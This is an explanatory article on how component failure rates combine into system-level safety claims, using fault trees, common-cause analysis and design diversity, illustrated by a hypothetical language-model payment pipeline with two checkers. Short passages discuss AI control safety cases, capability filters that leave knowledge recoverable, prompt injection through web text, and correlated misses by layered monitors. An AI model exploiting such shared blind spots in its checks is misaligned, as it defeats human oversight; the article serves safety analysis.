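# Compositional safety guarantees for AI systems: when the risks of components can be combined into a claim about the whole

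## What it means for safety to compose

Engineers usually check the parts of a large system before they check the whole. A compositional guarantee is a safety claim about the whole system that follows, by a stated rule, from separate claims about its parts and how they connect. Classical safety engineering has several such rules, and each holds only under conditions that its users have to check.

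AI developers face the same problem because they often deploy a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) as one part among many. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) define a large language model system as one or more models together with prompts, retrieved documents, memory stores, tools, monitoring components and human operators. They point out that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous when the model can write to a database, and they list compositional security as an open problem.

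Some properties compose easily. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, gives the example of weight, which can be found by weighing the pieces separately and adding up the results. According to the handbook, taking a system apart to analyze it works if each component operates independently and acts the same alone as it does in the whole, if there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and if an analyst can examine interactions two at a time and then combine the results. Weight meets these conditions, but it is doubtful that a language model acts the same alone as it does in a larger system, since its output depends on the text the other parts feed it.

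### Components, boundaries and hazards

A component is a part of a system with a stated interface. It can be a model, a tool, a rule checker, a service or a person. A learned component, such as a language model or an image classifier, is one whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. The interface is the declared account of how the component and its surroundings can affect each other. For conventional software, under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *Reusable Software Components* (2004), that account should cover configuration parameters, memory and timing requirements, external resources, communication protocols and the variables that other programs can access. A language model's declared interface is much shorter, just text in and text out, but the same channel carries questions, documents and commands, and the format does not separate them.

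Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a death, damage to property or a leak of sensitive information. In their example of a nuclear plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. The plant's engineers control the release but not these outside conditions, so the release is the hazard. Brake failure is a state of one component, so it is only a possible cause of a hazard. A proof that the brakes work therefore supports a safety claim about the car only when combined with a rule that links working brakes to the safety of the car.

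The analyst chooses what counts as the system, and a poor choice can hide the hazard completely. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Ferries moved the cars with their engines off, so the cars would not start when the boats docked, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst who studied only the car would have found that the device worked. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, attribute many system failures to boundaries drawn this narrowly. They expect AI to make the mistake easier, because a component that handles natural language becomes entangled with far more of the human world than its designers may notice.

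### Three kinds of claim about a component

The claim "this component never does X" calls for proof. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a current example for agents, which are language models that act through tools. The agent expresses its intended actions as program code, and a type checker (a program that inspects code before it runs) rejects any code that would forge access rights or leak protected information. The guarantee holds whether a careful engineer or a misaligned model wrote the code. On two benchmarks, agents worked under these restrictions with no significant loss in task performance. The guarantee is strong but narrow, because code that stays within its access rights can still pay the wrong supplier, and the proof does not rule this out unless somebody has included it in the property to be proved.

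A claim that a component does X with probability at most p has to be established by measurement, and very small values of p take a great deal of testing. For airliners, Bloomfield and Rushby put the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure at about one in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is only about even. Testing alone would therefore need roughly a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to support the airliner figure. Knowledge of the design reduces the testing needed. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without failure support a prediction for about 10n more. Bloomfield and Rushby think the inner workings of learned components are too opaque for anyone to justify such confidence in them at present.

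To establish even a modest p, testers have to draw their cases at random from the operational profile, the mix of inputs the component will meet in use, and they need a reliable way to tell a pass from a failure. So p describes the component under a particular pattern of use. If the component is moved into another system, its inputs change and the old figure may no longer apply.

"This component cannot do X" is a claim about a missing capability. Such claims are common in safety cases for advanced AI, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument: in an inability argument, the system lacks the ability to cause harm; in a control argument, it has the ability but safeguards hold it back; and in a trustworthiness argument, it has the ability but people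 can trust it not to use it. The distinction is not always clear in practice. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used" as an example of a claim from intrinsic limits, and puts training a model to refuse under the same heading, although a model that refuses may still have the ability to cause harm.

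In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) distinguish a gate, which removes a capability, from a filter, which withholds the output but leaves the capability in place. A model that scores no better than chance on a test of hazardous knowledge could have either, because the score is "evidence about behaviour, not about what remains reachable". Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly deleted knowledge by training a model a little further or by reading its internal states.

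Claims of inability are also the easiest for other components to invalidate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists as an open objection to one such argument that surrounding software, tools, memory and accumulated context might add an ability for stealth that the evaluated model lacked. The system could then have the ability even if the model's test result was correct. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) contains a formal proof that two agents can jointly reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone.

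### Why engineers want composition anyway

Cost is one reason. A company that has checked an operating system or a software library once would like to install it in many products without starting over, and the FAA wrote its 2004 guidance, which it still lists as active, with that motive in mind. Under the guidance, the developer states how much credit it seeks for each certification objective, what assumptions the credit rests on and what work remains for the company that builds the component into a larger system. If that company does not meet an assumption, it gets no credit. The remaining work includes integration tests, timing and memory analysis, a study of how data and control pass between the component and everything else, and tests on the aircraft itself. The FAA issues its letter of acceptance for the component only after it has approved a product that uses it.

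Another reason is that systems change constantly, and engineers would much prefer to recheck one altered part than the entire product. Under the same guidance, a changed component loses its earlier acceptance, and the people responsible have to trace which requirements, tests, timing margins and data flows the change affects. Rechecking the part alone is enough only if the analysis shows that the effects of the change stop at the part's interface. Language models make this harder. Natanzi and Tang observe that the suppliers of many leading models keep them closed and update them without notice, so a system's behaviour can drift even when its owner has not changed any code.

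The limits of testing are another reason to use composition. If nobody can run a complete system for a billion hours, a claim of one failure in a billion hours needs another basis. An obvious candidate is a rule that derives the claim from the failure rates of the parts, which are higher and can be tested. This is probably the most tempting use of composition, but it is also the use that depends most on the rule being correct, because no feasible test of the whole system would expose a mistake.

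### How interactions defeat the parts

*Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) describes the basic difficulty by distinguishing properties that people want most of the time from properties they want all the time. Most people can tolerate a laptop that occasionally freezes, but not one that catches fire. Engineers are quite successful at predicting everyday function from the components. However, properties that must hold all the time often fail, and investigations generally uncover an unexpected interaction among the components. An interaction that occurs once in a million runs has almost no effect on whether a property holds in 99 per cent of runs, but it is enough to violate a property that must hold in every run.

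Rushby says this is why regulators examine complete systems, and why the FAA certifies aircraft and engines but not components. The FAA does approve some individual parts, but it does not treat that approval as a judgment about the whole aircraft. Under the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*, a manufacturer can get approval to design and produce an article that meets a minimum performance standard, regardless of where the article will be installed. Installing it requires a separate approval, based on the requirements of a particular aircraft model. Even a certified engine must meet the installation rules for the aircraft that will carry it, according to the FAA's *Installation Requirements for Aircraft Engines*.

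Rushby sorts the troublesome interactions into two classes. Either components affect each other along a path nobody anticipated, or something unanticipated travels along a known path.

The crash of a Turkish DC-10 near Paris in March 1974 involved an interaction between components along an initially unforeseen path. According to the FAA, the rear cargo door came off at about 11,000 feet and the cargo compartment lost pressure. The cabin above was still pressurised, and the vents between the two were inadequate, so the cabin floor collapsed. This severed the flight control cables beneath the floor, and the crew could no longer control the aircraft's pitch. The flight controls had backups, but all the cables took the same route. A diagram of the control system would not have shown the cargo door. The path had become known before the crash, when another DC-10 lost its door over Ontario in June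 1972, suffered similar floor damage and landed safely. The manufacturer's fixes were not mandatory, and the Turkish aircraft had only some of them.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander is an example of unforeseen behaviour along a known path. Sensors in its landing legs were meant to detect touchdown and signal the software to shut off the descent engines. According to Leveson and Thomas, the legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected and the software met its requirements, so each would have passed a check against its own specification.

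Partitioning is the classical remedy for interactions along undeclared paths, because it leaves components only the declared paths for affecting one another. For unexpected behaviour along declared paths, the remedy is assume-guarantee reasoning, which pairs what a component requires of its surroundings with what it then delivers. Systems built on language models need both. If one user's data contaminates the memory that a model consults for another user, the two users have interacted along a path that the design never declared. If a model takes text in a web page for an instruction, the text has arrived by the ordinary path for web pages, but the resulting behaviour is unexpected. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider current AI components unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure by themselves.

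### A payment system as an example

Suppose a company uses a language model to read invoices and propose payments, one per run, and the model proposes a wrong payment in 1 of 100 runs. Every proposal is then checked by a rule checker, which is a conventional program that applies written rules about payees and amounts, and by a second language model, which reads the invoice and the proposal and looks for mistakes. Each misses 1 in 10 wrong proposals. If neither rejects the proposal, a payment service sends the money. The service itself pays wrongly in 1 of 100,000 runs, even when its instructions are correct. The hazard is that money leaves the company's account for the wrong payee or in the wrong amount.

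All four figures are claims of the "probability at most p" kind, and the company wants a single figure for the hazard. To choose a rule for combining them, it has to answer three questions.

"Misses 1 in 10" means one in ten wrong payments, not one in ten of all payments, so the figure depends on which wrong payments the testers used. A checker that catches nine in ten typing errors by human clerks may do much worse on a language model's errors, which can look plausible. "Wrong" also has to mean the same thing for every component. If the testers of the second model did not count a duplicate payment as wrong, its miss rate does not cover duplicates.

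The system's risk also depends on how its parts connect. In the example, either checker can block a payment. If it took both to block one, the system would be much more dangerous, even with the same four figures. It also matters whether the second model sees the rule checker's verdict before giving its own, and whether some forgotten route, such as an automatic retry after a network error, reaches the service without passing through the checkers.

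Over 100,000 runs, the first model proposes about 1,000 wrong payments. The rule checker and the second model each miss about 100 of these, but the miss rates alone do not show whether they miss the same 100 payments or two entirely different sets.

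## How fault trees combine component failures

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one system-level harm back to the component failures that could cause it. Engineers use it to find which combinations of failures are enough to cause the harm. If they know how likely each failure is, they can also use it to work out how likely the harm is. It is the standard way to combine figures like the payment company's four into one.

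Bell Labs developed fault tree analysis in 1961 to study a ballistic missile. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, write that a risk calculation early in the Apollo project gave the moon missions an unacceptably low chance of success, which put NASA off numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Despite this setback, millions of engineers now use fault trees daily, according to Katoen and Stoelinga in *Boosting Fault Tree Analysis by Formal Methods*.

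The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a landmark in the nuclear industry, used fault trees to estimate the odds of a core meltdown, which had never happened in a commercial plant. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history of the project, the trees were good at exposing unexpected weaknesses, but the odds they produced were realistic only if engineers had enough data and could imagine the important sequences of malfunctions. An outside review praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the Commission told its staff to be cautious with such techniques. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 revived interest, because the study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident.

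### Events, gates and the structure function

The top event of a fault tree is the harm under analysis. The basic events are the component failures that the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. The output of an AND gate occurs if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. Some trees also have voting gates, whose output occurs if at least k of n inputs do, but an analyst can always replace these with AND and OR gates. One event can feed several gates, so a fault tree need not branch like a tree, but it must not contain loops.

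The payment system has four basic events:

- M: the first model proposes a wrong payment.
- R: the rule checker misses it.
- C: the second model misses it.
- S: the payment service pays wrongly even though its instructions are correct.

Money goes astray if the first three happen together or if the fourth happens, so the top event is (M and R and C) or S.

Each basic event has the value 1 if it has happened and 0 if it has not. An AND gate has the value 1 if all its inputs do, and an OR gate has the value 1 if any input does. Working upwards from the basic events gives the value of the top event. The tree's structure function gives the top event's value for every combination of basic event values. The payment tree's four basic events have 16 combinations, and its structure function is 1 for nine of them. According to *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026), two trees with the same structure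 function are equivalent, even if their diagrams differ.

A tree built from AND and OR gates is coherent, which means that an additional failure can never repair the system. But if the second model crashes and all payments stop, the crash prevents the hazard, so the analyst must word the basic event as "the second model misses a wrong payment", not "the second model fails". Some extended notations include a NOT gate, but *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, notes that a tree in which a failure can repair the system often contains a modelling error.

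### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if no smaller set within it also causes the top event. The nine combinations that cause the hazard in the payment system are all cut sets, but only {S} and {M, R, C} are minimal. Each of the other seven adds unnecessary failures to one of these two.

To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst starts with a table that contains only the top event and repeatedly replaces gates with their inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go into the same row, and each input of an OR gate gets its own row. Once only basic events remain, the analyst deletes every row that contains all the events of another row. For the payment system, the OR gate at the top splits the table into two rows, one for the AND gate and one for S. The AND gate is then replaced by M, R and C, and neither row needs deleting.

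The minimal cut sets are informative even without probabilities. {S} has a single member, so a failure of the payment service alone can cause the hazard, and adding more checkers cannot bring the risk below the service's own failure probability of 1 in 100,000. A basic event that belongs to no minimal cut set cannot affect whether the top event occurs.

When the probability of each event is known, the minimal cut sets also show which improvements would most reduce the probability of system failure. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, analyses a protective system with two detection paths and two valves, which fails if both paths or both valves fail. Its fault tree has seven minimal cut sets of two events each. The pair of valves accounts for about 95 per cent of the total failure probability, so better sensors would hardly reduce it.

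### Computing the probability of the top event

For an AND gate with inputs A and B, the probability of the output is P(A) × P(B given A). If A and B are independent, this becomes P(A) × P(B). For an OR gate, it is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), where the last term corrects for counting the cases where both A and B occur twice in the first two terms.

In the payment example, the first model proposes a wrong payment with probability 0.01, and the rule checker misses 0.1 of these. Multiplying the two needs no assumption of independence, because the testers measured the checker's miss rate on wrong payments in the first place. The next multiplication does need one. The second model misses 0.1 of all wrong payments, but the calculation needs its miss rate on those that the rule checker has already missed. If the misses are independent, that rate is also 0.1, and the result is

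0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.00001 = 0.00011,

or about 1.1 in 10,000. (The correction for double counting is one in a billion.) Over 100,000 runs, about 10 wrong payments get past both checkers, and the service adds one error of its own.

If both checkers were needed to block a payment, the top event would be (M and (R or C)) or S. The chance that at least one checker misses a wrong payment is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The probability of the hazard would then be 0.01 × 0.19 + 0.00001, or about 19 in 10,000, which is 17 times the earlier figure.

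### When one event appears twice

Both calculations worked upwards one gate at a time. This method is fast, but it gives wrong answers when a single event feeds more than one gate.

Suppose two checkers consult the same list of approved suppliers. Each fails if the list is wrong (y) or if it has a fault of its own (x for the first checker, z for the second). Both fail if (x or y) and (y or z). *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, by Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, draws this tree as an example of an event with two parents. If x, y and z are independent and each has probability 0.1, then each OR gate has probability 0.19, and multiplying the two gives 0.036.

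This cannot be right, because y alone makes both checkers fail and has a probability of 0.1. The minimal cut sets are {y} and {x, z}. Both checkers fail if y happens, with probability 0.1, or if x and z happen without y, with probability 0.9 × 0.01. The true probability is therefore 0.109, about three times the result of gate-by-gate multiplication. The outputs of the two OR gates are not independent, even though the basic events are. Once the first checker has failed, the probability that the second has also failed rises from 0.19 to 0.57.

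Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2023), in *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials*, gives the example of a small aircraft whose two engines share one fuel tank. Each engine's rotor fails with probability 0.4, and the tank is empty with probability 0.3. The aircraft loses both engines with probability 0.412, whereas gate-by-gate multiplication would give 0.336.

The direction of the error depends on the gate. If a shared event feeds two branches that meet at an OR gate, as in (x and y) or (y and z), the shortcut gives 0.0199 when the true value is 0.019, so it slightly overstates the risk. If the branches meet at an AND gate instead, the shortcut understates the risk. Designers use AND gates to represent redundancy, so the shortcut is most misleading about backups.

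One remedy is to work from the minimal cut sets. Adding up their probabilities gives 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, which is slightly too high because the sum counts some cases twice. Jahanian describes this sum as the most conservative of several upper bounds in use. It works well only when failures are rare. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each, for which the sum is 1 and the true value is 0.65.

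Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's own method keeps the gate-by-gate procedure but leaves the probability of the shared event y as a symbol, L, until the branches meet. Each OR gate then has the value 0.1 + 0.9L, and their product is 0.01 + 0.18L + 0.81L². Since "y happened and y happened" means the same as "y happened", L² is replaced with L. The product simplifies to 0.01 + 0.99L, which gives 0.109 when L = 0.1. The method is fast for trees with few shared events. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg proves that computing the exact probability for trees in general is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every tree is very unlikely to exist.

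The example also shows a limit on what a supplier can usefully report about a component. The failure rate of 0.19 for each checker is correct, but nobody can calculate the risk of the pair from these two numbers. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) shows that the calculation needs a table with the probability of every joint outcome.

| First checker | Second checker | Probability |
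|---|---|---|
| works | works | 0.729 |
| fails | works | 0.081 |
| works | fails | 0.081 |
| fails | fails | 0.109 |

Any later gate can be evaluated from this table, using the last row for an AND gate and the last three rows for an OR gate. Components that share events can therefore still be combined, but doing so requires more information. The table doubles in size with each additional output, reaching 1,024 rows for ten checkers.

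Costs behave the same way. In Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's main example, an intruder has to pass a turnstile and then a door. The intruder can pass the turnstile by distracting the guard ($30) or forging a badge ($100), and the door by following an employee ($80) or using a forged badge. Adding the cheapest option for each obstacle gives $110, but the cheapest attack costs $100 because one forged badge opens both.

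### Component fault trees

Large fault trees are hard to maintain as a single drawing. Component fault trees divide the analysis by component, so an engineer who reuses a component can reuse its safety analysis too. *ALFRED* (Höfig, Zeller and Heilmann, 2021) explains that the analyst draws a small tree for each component and attaches it to the ports through which the component exchanges information with others. Failures that arrive at an input port are input failure modes, and failures visible at an output port are output failure modes. The analyst joins two components by connecting the output failure modes of one to the input failure modes of the other. Removing the input and output failure mode elements leaves an ordinary fault tree.

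Suppose the two checkers in the payment system act one after the other. A wrong payment leaves the rule checker if a wrong proposal arrives and the checker misses it. The second model has a tree of the same form. The payment service sends money wrongly if a wrong instruction arrives or if the service itself makes an error. Substituting each tree into the next gives (M and R and C) or S, the same formula as before. If the company replaces the second model, only that model's tree has to change.

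Greiner, Munk and Nordmann (2019), in *Compositionality of Component Fault Trees*, showed that this kind of substitution is sound. Roughly, they call a component's tree correct if the component's output is free of the failure in question whenever its inputs are free of every failure the tree lists. They proved that if two components' trees are correct, the combined tree is correct for the two components joined together. This is a compositional guarantee in the full sense, but it covers only the tree's logic, not its probabilities.

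Two of the theorem's conditions matter for learned components. The first is that components must be deterministic, meaning that each can produce at most one output in any given state. A language model that picks its words partly at random does not meet this condition, although its developers can remove the randomness. The second condition, correctness, is harder to meet because it would mean listing every kind of input defect that could lead the model to the wrong output.

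The analyst also has to decide which components are separate. An example in *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) has two identical processors and one power supply. The analyst models the processor once and uses the model twice, which creates two separate sets of basic events. The power supply appears once and feeds both processors. If a company uses the same language model in two places, it is not obvious whether the analyst should treat it as two separate components, like the processors, or as one shared component, like the power supply.

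Another difficulty is that every dependence has to pass through a port. Höfig and colleagues built a radio-controlled car whose software brakes when ultrasonic sensors detect an obstacle. A battery powers the sensors and a microcontroller runs the braking software, but neither exchanges data with the other components, so neither has a port through which its failures could spread. They declare such dependencies separately and assume that any failure of the supporting hardware causes every failure of the component that relies on it. This overestimates the risk, but it keeps the dependence in the analysis without tying the sensor's fault tree to one battery.

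### Dynamic fault trees

Everything so far depends only on which failures have happened, but sometimes the order matters. Suppose the payment company adds an alarm that recalls wrong payments within the hour. If the alarm breaks before a wrong payment, the company loses the money, but if it breaks the day after, the payment has already been recalled. An AND gate gives the same output in both cases, because both failures have happened.

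Dynamic fault trees have additional gates for such situations. A priority-AND gate fails only if its inputs fail in order from left to right. A spare gate switches to a backup when the main component fails, and fails when no backup is left. A functional-dependency gate makes several components fail at once when a trigger event occurs. Minimal cut sets cannot describe a dynamic fault tree, because the same failures may cause the top event in one order but not in another.

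Katoen and Stoelinga describe a method that gives every gate and basic event its own small state machine. The machine for a basic event waits for a random time and then sends a failure signal. The machine for an AND gate waits for signals from both inputs, in either order, and then sends its own. The machine for a priority-AND gate does the same if the left input fails first, but if the right input fails first, it enters a state from which it can never fail.

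Software then combines these machines into a single model of the whole tree. It joins two of them, hides the signals that no other machine uses, merges states that behave alike, and repeats this with the next machine. The result is usually a Markov chain, a model that moves randomly between states at known rates, from which the software computes the probability of the top event.

The number of states can become very large. In one benchmark, a fault-tolerant parallel computer, the step-by-step method never needed more than 1,325 states and took about a minute. An older program that treated the tree as a single object needed 32,757 states and more than three and a half hours to get the same answer. For a larger version of the computer, the step-by-step method needed up to 1.2 million states. However, Katoen and Stoelinga report that a modernised whole-tree method often produces intermediate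 models ten times smaller than those of the step-by-step method. This can happen because a machine built without knowledge of its surroundings has to allow for situations that never arise in the actual system.

If two gates in a dynamic tree need the same spare at the same moment and the design does not specify which one gets it, the analysis can only give a range for the failure probability. For one pump system, the range was 0.00586 to 0.00598. The meaning of the gates can also be ambiguous. *One Net Fits All* (2018) tries to unify the competing interpretations by translating each gate into a small Petri net, another kind of state-based model.

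### What the calculation requires

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a nuclear regulator's manual, defines a system as "a deterministic entity comprising an interacting collection of discrete elements". "Deterministic" here means that an analyst can clearly identify the system.

The list of basic events has to be finite and complete. A failure missing from the tree counts as impossible, and in a coherent tree an omission can only make the computed risk too low. Probably no one can write a complete list of the ways a language model can fail. The analyst can partly avoid this problem by choosing larger events. Vesely and colleagues advise stopping at the level where failure data are available, and "the second model misses a wrong payment" is a legitimate basic event with a measurable rate, whatever the reasons for the misses. But if the rule checker misses some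 payments for the same reasons, the tree no longer shows these shared causes.

Each basic event also needs a clear line between failed and working, because the structure function accepts only 0 and 1. This line is easy to draw for a valve that is either open or stuck. But a model's summary of a contract may be accurate in every sentence and still mislead, and two careful reviewers could disagree about whether it has failed. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe extensions that allow several degrees of failure, but these require larger probability tables, and somebody still has to define the degrees.

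The analyst has to know how the components connect. Suppose an automatic retry carries 1 in 100 wrong proposals past the checkers, independently of whether they would have caught them. This adds the cut set {M, retry}, and the probability of the hazard rises from 1.1 to about 2.1 in 10,000, although no component has become worse. If a model writes notes that it reads in a later run, one error can help cause the next, and the analyst has to cut this loop somewhere to obtain a tree. Vesely and colleagues point out that a changed design is a new system and needs a new analysis. An agent that chooses its tools as it runs may connect its components differently every time.

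Finally, the basic events have to be independent, or the tree has to show how they depend on each other. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg gives the usual justification for assuming independence, that dependent failures have a common cause, which the analyst should add to the tree as a shared event. In the supplier list example, once y is in the tree, x, y and z can be independent and the calculation is exact. This works only for causes that somebody has thought of. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that no automated method can find common causes from the tree alone, because those causes lie outside it, so the search depends on expert judgment. The payment tree contains no shared cause for the two checkers, so its figure of 1.1 in 10,000 holds only if none exists.

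## How independence between failures is argued and checked

The payment tree's figure of 1.1 in 10,000 assumes that the two checkers miss wrong payments independently, meaning that a miss by one does not change the probability of a miss by the other. Nobody has yet given a reason to believe this. Even without that assumption, the checkers' separate failure rates set an upper limit on the risk.

### What the separate failure rates establish

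If two failures have probabilities p1 and p2, the probability that both happen lies between max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) and min(p1, p2). The upper limit holds because two failures cannot coincide more often than the rarer one occurs. The lower limit is zero unless p1 and p2 add up to more than 1, in which case the failures must sometimes coincide. For example, failures with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 coincide with probability at least 0.3.

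Each checker in the payment system misses 10% of wrong proposals, so the share that both miss is between 0 and 10%. The first model makes a wrong proposal in 1 of 100 runs, and the payment service adds a further risk of 1 in 100,000. The probability of the hazard is therefore between 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 1,000. The company can claim the higher figure without knowing how the checkers' misses are related, but a single checker would give the same figure.

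Dependence between two failures is positive if one makes the other more likely. Whether this is harmful depends on how the system's components are connected. The table gives the expected number of wrong payments in 10,000 runs for the original design, in which either checker can block a payment, and for an alternative in which both must act to block it.

| The two checkers' misses | Either can block | Both needed to block |
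|---|---|---|
| never coincide | 0.1 | 20.1 |
| are independent | 1.1 | 19.1 |
| always coincide | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Positive dependence between failures raises the risk if harm requires every safeguard to fail, and lowers it if any single failure is enough. If two checkers always miss the same cases, the risk under either design is the same as with one checker.

The same pair of checkers can be in both situations at once. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of checks on AI agents' actions, Yang (2026) points out that a harmful action gets through only if every check misses it, while a false alarm from any one check stops a harmless action. If the payment company's checkers tend to make the same mistakes, the company will lose more money to wrong payments but hold up fewer legitimate ones than if their mistakes were independent.

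Engineers can often tighten the upper limit by measuring failure rates separately for different classes of input. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) describe this method for redundant software in *Design Diversity*. Suppose half of the wrong proposals concern domestic suppliers and half concern foreign ones. The rule checker misses 2 per cent of the domestic ones and 18 per cent of the foreign ones, and the second model does the reverse. Each misses 10 per cent overall, but in either class, at most 2 per cent of the wrong proposals can get past both. The upper limit for the hazard therefore falls from about 10 to about 2 in 10,000, without any assumption of independence. When Littlewood and colleagues applied the method to data from a software experiment, some of the upper limits were lower than the figures given by assuming independence and multiplying the overall rates.

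### The beta factor

The beta factor is the standard tool when engineers expect some positive dependence between failures but have no detailed data. This factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that are common-cause failures, meaning that the same cause also disables the other components.

Suppose two components each fail with probability 0.01, and β is 0.1. The shared cause then has probability 0.001, and each component fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.009. Both fail if the shared cause occurs or if each fails separately, which gives

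0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011.

If the failures had been independent, the probability of joint failure would have been 0.0001. The shared cause accounts for a tenth of each component's failures but more than nine tenths of the joint failures. A third component of the same kind would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too, and the probability that all three fail would still be about 0.0010.

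In a fault tree, the shared cause becomes a shared basic event, like the supplier list in the earlier example. For the payment system, a β of 0.1 would raise the hazard's probability from 1.1 to about 1.9 in 10,000.

The arithmetic is easy, but a new component has no record of past failures from which to estimate β. For software, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) raised a more basic objection in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together, because the chance of a coinciding error probably varies with the input, and they built their model around that variation.

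### Why separately written programs fail together

A backup copy of a program has the same faults as the original, so it gives the same wrong answer to the same input. One remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task. Airbus did this for the A320's flight control software, although the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Boeing decided against this approach for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important defence against errors in the requirements.

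Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs written by teams working independently do not necessarily fail independently, although early users of the method tended to assume they would.

Their argument starts with all the programs that a team might write for a given task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that fail on x, which is a measure of how difficult x is. Now draw two programs at random, independently of each other. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), whatever the other does, so both fail with probability θ(x)². To find the probability that both fail on a random input, average θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

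P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the result under independence. The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally difficult. Otherwise, pairs of programs fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts.

Suppose θ is 0.5 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.05 of inputs on average. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.05², or 0.0025, of inputs. But both can fail only on the difficult tenth, where the probability that both fail is 0.25. The actual joint failure rate is therefore 0.025, ten times higher than independence predicts, even though the two teams worked separately. If the first program has failed, the input must be a difficult one, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 0.05 to 0.5.

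Assuming independence can greatly understate how often two programs fail together. In a small artificial example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37 per cent. If the failures were independent, the pair would fail together on only about 0.003 per cent. Adding the second program prevents about a third of the failures, far short of the hundredfold reduction that independence would give.

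Even when failures are rare, assuming they are independent can make a system look safer than it is. Eckhardt and Lee showed this with an assumed distribution in which, on about 99 per cent of inputs, no program fails, and on the rest, at most one program in ten fails. Each program fails with probability 0.0002, and the system takes a majority vote. To get the system's failure probability below one in a billion, a designer who assumed independence would use five programs, but would need seventeen under this distribution. If more than half of all programs fail on some inputs, adding programs makes the system worse on those inputs, because a wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote.

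The formula also gives a cautious bound. If no input causes more than a fraction m of the programs to fail, θ(x)² is never larger than m × θ(x), so the average pair fails together with probability at most m times the failure probability of one program. In the example with the difficult tenth, this gives 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, which is the exact value. Littlewood and colleagues obtain a similar bound from the highest probability that any one fault is present in a program, provided that each fault appears or not independently of the others. An assessor who believes that no fault appears in more than one program in ten could then claim that a pair is, on average, at least ten times as reliable as a single program. The gain is modest, but the claim is easier to defend than one based on squaring the failure rate.

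These results are averages over all the pairs that teams might produce. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, in which case they never fail together. An engineer cannot use the model to determine whether a given pair is like that, and the model's variance is practically impossible to estimate for a new project, since estimating it would take a large number of separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that an engineer with two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands cannot claim one failure in a million for the pair, and has to measure the pair.

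### Two different development processes

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same pool, so an input that is difficult for one team is, on average, equally difficult for the other. The payment system's two checkers are made very differently. A programmer wrote the rules of one, while the other learned from text.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to such cases by giving each development process its own difficulty function, θA and θB. On a given input x, both programs fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

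P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

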